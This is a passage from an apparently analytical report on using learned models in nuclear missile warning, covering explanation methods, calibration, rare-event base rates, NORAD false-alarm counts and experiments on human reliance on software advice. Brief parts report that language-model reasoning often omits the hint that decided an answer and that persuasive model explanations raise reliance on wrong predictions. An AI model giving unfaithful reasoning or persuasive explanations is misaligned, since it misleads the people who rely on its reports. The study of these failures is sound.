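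| Grad-CAM | 0.03 to 0.3 seconds | 5 seconds | Where in the frame did the score come from? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds | Which pixels raised the score above the baseline's? |
| LIME | 1.5 to 50 seconds | 5 seconds | Which patches does the score depend on? |
| SHAP | 0.002 seconds (FastSHAP) to 65 seconds (Kernel SHAP) | 5 seconds for a short list | How much did each feature add? |
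| Counterfactual | About 3 seconds (estimate) | 5 seconds for a sentence | What would have to differ for no alarm? |
| Similar past cases | Under 1 second (estimate) | 20 seconds for four pictures | Which recordings does this resemble? |
| Scorecard | Almost none | 10 seconds | Which rules raised the alarm? |
| Language-model reasoning | Up to about 27 seconds (estimate, at 50 words a second) | 28 seconds to almost 6 minutes | What reasons does the text give? |

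The last row uses the lengths of reasoning texts in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). For three reasoning models, the median text ran from 675 to 8,184 characters, depending on the model and the type of prompt. An officer reading at normal speed would finish only about half of an 8,184-character text in the three minutes. In earlier tests that Young cites, unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not a sign of quality.

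Computing time was an obstacle in 2016, when LIME took ten minutes to produce an explanation. It no longer is for a single alert, because every slow method has a faster variant and engineers can have the program prepare the explanation before the officer asks for it.

If a warning showed a large attack, an officer would not have time to look at a map for every missile. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles. One processor could make 2,020 Grad-CAM maps in about 54 seconds, and ten could do it in about five. But an officer who spent five seconds on each map would need 2 hours and 48 minutes. Looking at twenty would take 100 seconds, more than half of the time available. Twenty might be enough if one fault had produced all the tracks, but another program would have to choose them or summarise the rest.

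Miller distinguishes between judging the situation and judging the decision aid, and in his medical example an explanation of the aid's diagnosis helps only with judging the aid. The officers of 1979 judged the situation directly by checking the raw satellite data and the radars. An officer who spends thirty seconds on a heat map has thirty seconds less for that check, and if the model received only infrared data, no explanation of its score can include what the radar detected.

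## How a model can say how sure it is, and why rare attacks defeat the number

A heat map or a list of features can show an officer what a model responded to, but the officer still has to decide how far to believe the alarm. The quickest way for a console to help is to show a number. The learned model in the sunlit-cloud example gave its frame a launch score of 0.90, which looks like a 90 percent chance that a missile is in the air. Officers can reasonably read such a score as a probability only after engineers have compared it with the outcomes of many similar cases. Engineers have thousands of missile launches to use for that comparison, but no nuclear attacks.

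### What a score of 0.90 means

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. For each frame, its last layer produces a raw number called a logit, which can be any size, positive or negative. A fixed formula then squeezes the logit $z$ into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The formula turns a logit of 2.2 into 0.90, but it would turn any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a score in that range isn't necessarily an accurate probability. Only training connects the score to real launches, and training tends to make it overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues observed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that once a large network sorts almost all its training examples correctly, further training can still reduce the penalty by making the network more confident about them. In one of their image networks, the error rate on new pictures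 fell from 29 to 27 percent during a stretch of training that made its probabilities less accurate.

The mix of training examples also affects the score. Suppose engineers train a model to recognise attacks, using equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless launches. A score of 0.90 then means, at best, odds of nine to one among cases from that even mix. Real events are nothing like an even mix, so the odds need a correction:

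$$\text{real odds} = \text{score odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of an attack in the real world}}{\text{odds of an attack in the training data}}$$

If 5 in every million real events are attacks, the score of 0.90 corresponds to a chance of about 45 in a million, and even a score of 0.999 corresponds to only about 0.5 percent. The correction takes one line of code, but somebody has to supply the real-world odds of an attack.

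### Checking confidence against results

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the output is right. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat Y$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the stated confidence. Of 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right.

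Engineers estimate the mismatch by sorting test cases into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of test cases, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. In an invented test of 1,000 frames, a model answers 950 with a confidence of 0.99 and gets 98 percent right, then answers 50 with a confidence of 0.80 and gets 60 percent right. The expected calibration error is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 2 percent. The error is this low even though the model is off by 20 points on the uncertain frames, which are the ones an officer would worry about. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting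 the largest gap in any bin when the stakes are high.

Averaging does even more harm when the important event is rare. If 5 events in a million are attacks, a program that always answers "no attack" with complete confidence has a calibration error of 5 in a million, so a contractor could truthfully report a tiny error for a warning model that would miss every attack. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make a similar point in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, where they note that a program that reports the base rate for every case is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. They add that the Brier score, another common measure, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is also insensitive to rare events.

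### Temperature scaling

The best-known repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the squeezing formula:

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

Engineers choose $T$ with labelled examples they kept out of training. With a $T$ of 2, the cloud frame's score would drop from 0.90 to 0.75. The ranking of the frames stays the same, and a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5, so the alarm would still sound.

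In the 2017 tests, temperature scaling cut the calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.53 percent to 1.26 percent on a set of photographs in 100 categories. A more elaborate correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the error to 25.49 percent because it fit quirks of the 5,000 held-out images.

Guo and colleagues assume that the training examples, the held-out examples and the new cases all come from the same source. When that is true, temperature scaling brings average confidence close to average accuracy. The assumption fails for a first nuclear attack because no held-out recording would show one.

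Ovadia and colleagues tested models on new cases that were increasingly unlike the old ones. For image models, they applied 16 types of distortion to the test pictures, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew, whatever method they used. Temperature scaling did well under slight distortion but badly when it was strong. In another test, they randomly replaced some categories in 37 million records of online advertisements. There, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than no correction, so a correction fitted to old data can do harm.

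Researchers still study temperature scaling. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) used it as the baseline in examining newer families of image models, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) covers its mathematical properties. Newer networks may well be better calibrated before scaling than those of 2017. But $T$ is still one number fitted to past cases, and improving the method does not provide recordings of an attack to fit it to.

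### Several networks in place of one

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The program averages their scores. If five networks score a frame at 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.88, the average is 0.90 and the networks broadly agree. If they give 0.98, 0.20, 0.75, 0.10 and 0.97, the average is 0.60, and the spread suggests that the training data did not determine how to score that frame.

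Ensembles did best overall in the 2019 comparison, and their advantage tended to grow as the data changed. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks but found that five gave most of the benefit. They also tested whether the gain came simply from having more adjustable numbers, and found that doubling the size of a single network did not help under strong distortion. On handwritten digits, however, a different method did best, though it was hard to use on larger tasks. A ranking from photographs may therefore not hold for infrared recordings.

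No theorem guarantees that an ensemble will detect an unfamiliar input. Engineers rely on the networks to disagree when they lack evidence, which they often do, but not always. All five networks might well have classified the 1983 reflection as a launch, as the Soviet computer did. Their agreement can look like five independent confirmations on a screen, but the networks share one set of training data, so they are open to a common-cause error. They could also all be wrong about a first attack, because their training data would not include one.

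### Lists of possible answers

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a mathematical guarantee. Engineers take $n$ labelled recordings that the model has not trained on and, for each one, record how far the model's score for the true label fell short of 1. They sort these shortfalls and choose a cutoff high enough to cover, for example, 99 percent of them. For a new frame, the console lists every label whose shortfall is within the cutoff. It might show "launch" alone, or "launch or sunlight" if both are within the cutoff.

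The guarantee is

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $C(X)$ is the list for input $X$ and $\alpha$ is the error rate the engineers chose, here 1 percent. It holds for any model, even a poor one. It requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the new case could be shuffled in among the old recordings without changing any of the probabilities. A normal test launch from a familiar site might meet this condition, but the first launch in a nuclear war would not.

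Even with exchangeability, the guarantee covers only the average over all events. If attacks make up 5 events in a million, a system could leave "attack" off the list during every attack and still include the correct label 99 percent of the time. Engineers can avoid this by setting a separate cutoff for each label, but a 99 percent guarantee on attacks would then require recordings of at least 99 attacks. With none, the system can keep the guarantee only by putting "attack" on every list, including the list for a weather satellite's launch. Those lists would accurately reflect the limits of the data, but they would not help an officer tell an attack from a harmless launch.

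Some versions of conformal prediction reweight the old recordings to account for changed conditions. To do this, engineers must know how much more likely each kind of input has become, and nobody knows that for an attack.

### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

A program can also detect out-of-distribution inputs and warn the officer that the score may be worthless. It can measure how far the new frame lies from the archived ones, or treat a very uncertain score as a sign that the frame is unfamiliar.

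Uncertainty scores are a weak signal that an input is unfamiliar, since models often give high confidence to inputs unlike any they have encountered. Ovadia and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits and then tested them on images for which no digit was the right answer. Most methods still produced confident answers. *Trust Issues* (2020) similarly reports that uncertainty estimates for medical records do not reliably detect cases unlike the training data. Other detectors learn from a collection of unfamiliar examples or add a "none of the above" category, and these work best when new unfamiliar inputs resemble the collected examples.

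Engineers can control how often a detector flags familiar inputs, but they can't guarantee that it will flag every unfamiliar one. It might correctly flag a first attack, because hundreds of simultaneous launches would look unlike anything in the archive. But it would also be correct to flag a new kind of sunlight reflection, a fault in a new satellite, or a simulation shown on the live screens by mistake. The flag would not help the officer tell which of these had happened.

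With abstention, a model gives no answer when its confidence is too low or the input is too strange. Guo and colleagues give civilian examples, in which a diagnostic network passes uncertain cases to a doctor and a self-driving car relies more on its other sensors. Abstention works well on familiar data, because engineers can set the confidence threshold so that the remaining answers reach a chosen accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues tested it on changed data by discarding every answer below a threshold and measuring the accuracy of the rest. Ensembles usually did best, but some other methods still gave confident wrong answers, and no threshold removes those without also removing correct ones.

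In missile warning, abstention could be very useful if it came early. An officer who saw "cannot judge" would turn at once to the raw images and the radar, with no verdict on the screen to argue against. But a model that abstained on 1 percent of events at a centre handling 3,500 a year would do so about every ten days, and nearly all of those events would be harmless. In an actual attack it might abstain on everything, leaving the officer to make the most important decision without its help. That is acceptable only if the officer can still look at the other evidence, which an early-fusion model could remove.

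### Confidence in words

A language model that summarises a warning or estimates an adversary's intent can write "I am 85 percent confident", but this percentage differs from a classifier's score. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Those probabilities apply to wording, so they are split between "probably a launch" and "likely a launch" although the two phrases mean the same thing. To get a probability for the claim itself, engineers could ask the question many times and count how many answers agree in meaning. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* cites work on how language models can become calibrated on meaning even though they train on tokens.

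The written "85 percent" is text that the model generates, and nothing in that process forces it to match the token probabilities or the model's record of right answers. Young found in experiments that written reasoning often left out the hint that had decided an answer, and a written percentage could also fail to reflect a reason for doubt.

Engineers can test a language model's stated confidence as they would any other confidence figure, by collecting thousands of answers with known outcomes. By the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in $n$ independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by $n$, at the 95 percent confidence level. To support a claim of 99.9 percent accuracy, engineers would therefore need about 3,000 independent answers with no mistakes. They could run that test for missile identification. For the question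 of whether a government is preparing a nuclear attack, there is no set of past cases with known answers, so a language model's percentage is only an untested estimate.

### Five attacks in a million events

Suppose that the scores were perfect and the sensors had known error rates. A warning would still be hard to interpret, because attacks are so rare. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not describe any real sensor. Assume that 5 events in a million are attacks. This figure is the prior, the probability before any evidence arrives. The sensor raises an alarm in 99 percent of attacks (its detection rate) and in 0.1 percent of harmless events (its false-positive rate). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

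$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the prior, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. It is easier to follow with counts. Among a million events, the sensor catches all five attacks, near enough, and raises about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm is therefore real in 5 cases out of 1,005, or about 0.5 percent. A sensor that is right 99.9 percent of the time on harmless events has produced an alarm that is almost certainly false.

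A second sensor of equal quality makes an alarm much more reliable if it is independent of the first, which is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology. The second sensor would confirm 4.9 of the five attacks and repeat only one of the 1,000 false alarms. When both sensors raise an alarm, the chance of an attack is 4.9 out of 5.9, or about 83 percent.

If the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both use the same faulty software, it confirms 100 false alarms instead of one, and the chance of an attack drops to about 4.7 percent. Each sensor still has the same detection and false-positive rates when engineers test it alone. They can find the problem only by testing the two together and looking at the rare cases when one is wrong.

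*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists "improved warning confidence" as one of the opportunities these technologies offer. The interviews show no consensus. The arithmetic supports the claim of improved confidence if the new technology adds sensors that fail for different reasons. If it only adds analysis of the same data, the displayed confidence may rise without the warning becoming more reliable.

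The prior matters just as much. In a crisis, an attack might be a thousand times more likely than usual, which makes the prior 5 in a thousand. A single alarm then means about an 83 percent chance of attack, the same as two independent alarms on a quiet day. The sensor, its settings and the infrared image could be identical in the crisis and on the quiet day.

A crisis would probably also bring more false alarms, with more missiles in the air, more jamming and tired crews. If the false-positive rate rose tenfold, the probability that a single alarm in a crisis was real would drop from 83 percent to about 33 percent. An officer would need to know how much the crisis had changed both the chance of an attack and the false-positive rate, and is unlikely to have a good figure for either.

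### What engineers can and cannot measure

Engineers can measure the false-positive rate because harmless events happen every day. Strategic Command's instruction, which Hayes quotes, defines a false report, a missed missile, a double report of one missile and a missile identified as the wrong type, so staff can count each kind of error in theatre warning. Wars and tests also provide a detection rate for ordinary missiles. This rate is useful evidence about nuclear missiles too, because a rocket's exhaust is hot whatever its warhead. But a nuclear attacker would try to blind or confuse the sensors, and no test can establish how well they would work under those conditions.

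The unknown detection rate matters most when the two sensors disagree. In the illustrative crisis, suppose the satellite raises an alarm and the radar does not. If the radar would detect 99 percent of attacks, the missing radar alarm is strong evidence against an attack, and the chance of one falls from 83 percent to about 5 percent. If jamming or a low trajectory means that the radar would detect only half of them, the chance falls only to about 71 percent. Officers in 1979 treated clear radars as a reason to reject the warning, and they were right. That reasoning depends on the radar's detection rate, which nobody has ever observed in an attack.

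The prior probability that a launch is an attack is even harder to estimate, because it depends on politics, on what an adversary fears and on how many harmless launches there are, rather than on the sensor. If the danger of war stays the same while harmless launches become ten times as common, the prior for each launch falls to about a tenth of its previous value. A sensor model that learned its prior from an old archive would then overestimate the chance of an attack.

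Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled the risk that the United States or Russia would misread a false alarm and start a nuclear war. They used fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine, and a standard model of events that occur at random. The officer has a different question, which is whether the alarm is false. RAND found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method of assessing even the risk of inadvertent war.

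A serious argument against relying on a low prior is that an attacker who wanted surprise would choose a time when everyone believes an attack is unthinkable. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, worried that this belief would make people hesitate during a real attack. A very low prior protects against false alarms but also makes real warnings harder to believe. Whether to risk acting on a false alarm or dismissing a real warning is a political choice that shouldn't be left by default to a sensor model.

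### What the conference counts show

Marsh's thesis has the best public data on how often the system had to make such judgements. Its counts come from NORAD and cover three kinds of conference between duty officers and commanders.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences to evaluate possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
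| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

Officers held 999 conferences to evaluate possible threats in seven years, about one every two and a half days. Only six events went on to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders, and all six were false alarms. They were among 6,665 events in the years 1978 to 1980, a rate of 0.09 percent, which is close to the illustrative false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The match is partly luck, since NORAD counted the alarms that remained after people had checked the data, while the example describes a single sensor. But the figures do show that a warning centre can measure its false-alarm rate.

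Changes in procedure can also alter these counts. The number of conferences to evaluate possible threats rose almost sixfold between 1977 and 1983. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. She also writes that after 1980 NORAD would probably stop the process if the sensor site could not confirm a launch, which may help explain why the last column returns to zero. A model calibrated on the events of 1977 would have received a very different stream of events six years later, even though no war had occurred.

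The counts are much less useful for estimating the prior. None of the 18,795 conferences involved an attack, but by the rule of three, the chance that a given event was an attack could still have been as high as 160 in a million, 32 times the illustrative prior. A single alarm from the illustrative sensor would then mean a 14 percent chance of attack, compared with 0.5 percent under the illustrative prior. Seven years without an attack are too few to show which prior is closer to the truth. The rule also assumes that every event carries the same risk, which is wrong if the danger is concentrated in a few weeks of crisis.

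Another way to judge the prior is to convert it into a yearly risk. At the 1983 rate of 3,549 conferences, a prior of 5 in a million per conference means a 1.8 percent chance of an attack each year, or one attack in about 56 years. Some readers will find that too high and others too low, but any figure is a judgement about international politics, and the probability that an alarm signals a real attack depends on it.

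Marsh used the same counts to estimate how often two kinds of sensor would raise false alarms together. She assumed one false alarm a year, slightly more than six in seven years, and that false alarms arrive randomly and independently. For land-based missiles, a second false alarm would have to follow within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, so she expected such a coincidence about once in 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, the window is nine minutes, so she expected one about every 58,400 years. She concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident if it waited for both kinds of sensor to agree.

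Her result depends on the assumption that the two kinds of sensor produce false alarms independently. If one in ten false alarms also reached the second kind of sensor, as in the illustrative example, a double false alarm would occur about once in ten years. People would still have to believe the alarm and a president would still have to act on it, so this is not an estimate of how often accidental war would occur. But it shows how much a shared fault could matter, and a learned model that processes both sensors' data is one way to create such a fault.

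Marsh also noticed that if officers have just judged one alarm false, a second one soon afterwards can be evidence that the equipment has failed. The Soviet computer of 1983 showed its highest reliability level for all five launches it reported, and the officer on duty had to infer the fault himself.

### What a "high confidence" label leaves out

In the procedure Marsh describes, NORAD's commander told the president that confidence was either high or low. High confidence meant that more than one kind of sensor had confirmed the threat, but a president might reasonably have taken it to mean that an attack was very likely.

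The table applies Marsh's rule to the illustrative sensors, on a quiet day and in a crisis with a prior a thousand times higher.

| Evidence | Label under Marsh's rule | Chance of an attack, quiet day | Chance of an attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | Low | 0.5% | 83% |
| Two sensors that share one in ten false alarms | High | 4.7% | 98% |
| Two independent sensors | High | 83% | 99.98% |

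A "high" rating can mean that the chance of attack is anywhere from 4.7 percent to almost certain. A "low" in a crisis can mean the same chance of attack as a "high" on a quiet day. To interpret the rating, the president would also need to know how likely an attack was before the alarm and whether the sensors could have failed together.

Blair's more recent account describes three levels of confidence, but the public does not know what evidence each level requires. With a learned model, detail would also be lost earlier. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 raise the same alarm, and the score may no longer be available by the time a commander speaks on the conference call. Sending the score up the chain would preserve more information, but it could also mislead, because a president who heard "99 percent" would probably not know that the figure came from a balanced set of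 simulated attacks. Experiments are needed to determine how people respond to such figures.

The false radar report of 3 October 1979, which reached the White House as an indication "with high confidence", led to one of the six threat assessment conferences, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. The report came from only one kind of sensor, so under Marsh's later rule its confidence would have counted as low. People in the chain had used "high confidence" to mean different things.

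A label can also lead people to count the prior twice. Suppose a commander hears one alarm during a crisis, takes the political situation into account and reports that an attack is likely, meaning about an 83 percent chance. The president, unaware that the commander has already allowed for the crisis, raises the odds a thousandfold because of it and arrives at 99.98 percent. The crisis may also be left out altogether, if the commander reports only what the sensors show and expects the president to consider the politics, while the president assumes the commander has already done so. With a minute for the briefing, neither is likely to ask whether the other has included the crisis.

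## What experiments show about people who receive explanations under time pressure

An officer who receives a heat map, a list of reasons or a confidence figure has only minutes to use it. Psychologists and computer scientists study how people use such explanations by giving them a task and software that is sometimes wrong, then changing what the software displays. Most of the experiments below tested students or paid online volunteers, one tested hospital staff, and none tested warning crews.

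The experiments measure three outcomes, which often change independently. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. Speed is how long a person takes to decide. Rejection is the share of the software's wrong outputs that the person overrules, and it matters most when a missile warning is false. If the software is usually right, rejection has little effect on accuracy, so a study can correctly report more accurate decisions even though people caught no more of the software's errors.

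### Advice with a countdown running

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave 316 online volunteers logic puzzles about sick aliens. Each puzzle listed symptoms and rules, and the volunteer had to pick one medicine. Some volunteers had a timer set to the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. It turned red at zero, but they could still answer late.

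The software recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a valid but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. The reason it gave was always an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine. One group received the advice immediately, and another had to answer alone first and could then change the answer.

| Help | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds, no timer | Seconds, timer | Followed poor advice, no timer | Followed poor advice, timer |
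|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice at once | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

When volunteers saw the advice at once, the timer almost halved their time per puzzle and lowered their accuracy by only three points. But it also made them follow poor advice, meaning a wrong or inferior medicine, 18 points more often. This barely affected accuracy because most of the advice was good.

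Every recommendation in the experiment came with an explanation, so the effect of the explanation can't be separated from that of the recommendation. Swaroop and colleagues say recommendations without explanations still need to be tested. The rise in overreliance was also less clear in their earlier run, where 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks. Overreliance rose from 51 to 56 percent in that run, which could be chance.

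In the earlier run, people who had worked against the timer kept roughly the same pace after it disappeared. If warning officers behave the same way, a crew that has drilled for speed may decide quickly even when it has minutes to spare.

The order in which people receive advice seems to matter because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments that fit this. When the software's prediction came first, people with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. When people made their own judgement first, those with more time were more willing to adopt the software's advice. A short deadline therefore seems to strengthen the first answer, whether it came from the software or the person, and on a watch floor where the alarm starts the clock, that answer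 comes from the machine.

### Showing more of the software's reasoning

A group at the University of Western Australia has better isolated the effect of explanations, using a task it designed with Australia's defence research agency in mind. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles should carry out a mission. They consider each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and visibility to others, along with conditions such as rain on the route. A program called the Recommender proposes one of the two. Researchers in this field use "transparency" to mean how much of the software's reasoning a display shows.

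Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave this task to 131 students, with 200 missions each and at most 25 seconds per mission. The Recommender was wrong on a quarter of the missions. In the low-transparency half, the display showed only how much weight the Recommender put on each factor. In the high-transparency half, it added bar graphs with every score the Recommender had calculated and the conditions it had taken into account. This display contained the evidence for every error. For example, if the Recommender had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph but still visible on the map.

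The table gives averages for the students who received no confidence labels. The effect sizes are for all 131 students and use partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation in the results that the display accounts for. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

| Outcome | Low transparency | High transparency | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% | 0.34 |
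| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% | None detected |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 | 0.16 |
| Seconds for a correct decision | 11.9 | 10.7 | 0.09 |

The students became faster and accepted more good advice, but still let through more than a quarter of the bad advice. The sensitivity measure can hide this. It comes from signal detection theory and combines the share of right recommendations a person accepts, $H$, with the share of wrong ones the person accepts, $F$:

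$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A larger $d'$ means a person is better at telling good advice from bad, and a more negative $c$ means a stronger general tendency to agree. In the experiment, $H$ rose while $F$ stayed the same, so $d'$ went up and $c$ went down. The paper's title is therefore correct, although the students did not reject more errors.

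The overall gain was also modest. With the program's 75 percent reliability, the table's figures work out to about 82 percent correct decisions with low transparency and 86.5 percent with high transparency. The same students made 84 percent of decisions correctly in their practice missions, without any program. The comparison is rough because practice came first, but a program that explained little seems to have been of little use to them.

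*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two more experiments, with 73 and 88 students, time limits of 24 and 30 seconds, and a program that was right 80 percent of the time. High transparency again raised the acceptance of right advice, by 0.43 and 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's d, where 0.5 counts as medium). It did not raise the rejection of wrong advice in either experiment, and this time the gain in sensitivity was too small to be statistically reliable.

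The 2025 paper pools six of the group's experiments. On average, high transparency made people faster at correct decisions, more likely to accept right advice and more inclined to agree in general, but no better at rejecting wrong advice. This is the best evidence on the question, and the pattern is consistent. However, all six experiments used almost the same task, so they can't show whether the pattern would hold for infrared images.

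Results from other tasks are more mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, includes one study in which people given more transparency improved at both accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones. It also covers work in which better displays led to faster responses to system upsets and faster evasive manoeuvres by drones. But *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* cites studies that found no benefit, and one where decisions got worse because people agreed with the program too readily.

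That paper's own experiment may be the most relevant to missile warning. As Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft summarise it, the researchers told participants beforehand how reliable the program would be in the next set of missions. High transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the program was unreliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable, possibly because they then saw no reason to study the display. A warning model that had sorted thousands of routine launches correctly would also be known as highly reliable.

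Only one of the group's papers, Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, varies the deadline. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds. The shorter limit made their use of the advice less accurate and raised the workload they reported. High transparency helped overall, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter limit.

Students in the 2024 experiment had needed about 14 seconds to decide correctly without the program, so many people with a 12-second limit could not have worked out the answer themselves and had to trust the program or guess. A warning officer is in a similar position, because the limit is up to 180 seconds but an independent answer from ground radar may take ten minutes to arrive.

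### Confidence labels that were exactly right

The 2024 experiment also tested a confidence display under ideal conditions. For 67 of the students, the Recommender reported being "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that these meant it would be right 90 and 60 percent of the time, and they arranged the missions to make this true. Engineers could never calibrate a warning model this well for attacks.

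The confidence labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but the students did use them. When the label was "highly confident", they decided almost two seconds faster and accepted 91 percent of correct recommendations, compared with 87 percent under the lower label. But they rejected only 64 percent of wrong recommendations, compared with 74 percent, which cancelled out the gain. The effect size for both changes was 0.23, which is large.

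People were least likely to catch the software's errors when it reported the most confidence. In 1983, the top reliability score made Petrov more suspicious, but he knew the computer well. The students had no such knowledge to help them question the label.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also review studies with different results. Pilots who received updated confidence information about an icing aid were less prone to follow it blindly than pilots who knew only its general reliability. But many of them disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, even when it was right. In another series of experiments, people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. A graded confidence figure did not help them, whether it was shown as a rating, as odds or as a percentage. Changing the format of a confidence figure does not seem to make it easier to interpret.

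### How long people look

These findings depend on people reading what the display offers, and Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that many do not. Their 283 online volunteers predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each volunteer made a first choice, saw the software's suggestion, and then made a final choice, with no time limit. The software was right in 11 of 15 cases, and its explanations used coloured highlights, a bar chart or text to show which facts about the student had counted most.

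Volunteers spent less than five seconds on the software's suggestion and its explanation in 45 percent of cases. The researchers had hidden an instruction in one explanation, asking readers to choose the wrong answer to show they were paying attention. Of the volunteers shown the instruction, 87 percent missed it. The software had agreed with the volunteer's first choice in all of those cases, so they had little reason to read on. Across the experiment, people spent a little over half as long on suggestions that agreed with them as on those that did not.

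In a crisis, an officer who already expects an attack and whose screen shows one would be the least likely to read the explanation.

The format of the explanation affected how long people took far more than most of the other factors the researchers examined. Compared with no explanation, highlights roughly doubled the time, the bar chart tripled it and the text quadrupled it, although all three carried the same information. *Less or More* (2025), which tested explanations on very small screens, also found that they slowed people down. Unstructured text added about 2.4 times as much delay as a structured version. But volunteers understood the software's advice better when they had an explanation.

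In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, final choices made in under two seconds were right 75 percent of the time, while those that took more than 20 seconds were right 67 percent of the time. Harder cases probably took longer. Volunteers were right 65.5 percent of the time alone and 72.3 percent with the software. The software scored about the same by itself, so they would have done equally well by always following its suggestions.

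*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a bare prediction with predictions accompanied by explanations from a language model, some of them deliberately persuasive. People relied on the software more when it gave explanations, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. Accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive version also made people slower, though the effect was small (0.03). The experiment started timing only after the whole explanation had appeared on the screen, word by word, so the real delay was longer.

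This result is relevant to the last position in the warning chain, where a language model summarises the evidence for a commander. The summary could make the commander more confident in a false warning, and reading it could use up part of the five minutes in which staff must also reach the president.

### What a check costs

One account of many of these results is that people have limited time and effort, so they check a machine's output only when checking seems worthwhile. An explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes checking easier than solving the whole task unaided. If checking the explanation takes as long as solving the task, people will either ignore the software and work alone or accept its answer without checking it. Mastrianni and colleagues use this idea to interpret mixed findings, in which explanations lowered overreliance in some experiments and raised it in others. They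 suggest that explanations may work better on hard or well-rewarded tasks because the benefit of reading them is more likely to outweigh the effort.

The trade can be written as a simple inequality. Checking pays when

$$w \times r \times L > c$$

where $w$ is the chance that the output is wrong, $r$ the chance that the check would reveal the error, $L$ the loss from letting it through, and $c$ the cost of the check in time and effort. People act on their own impression of these quantities, which may be mistaken.

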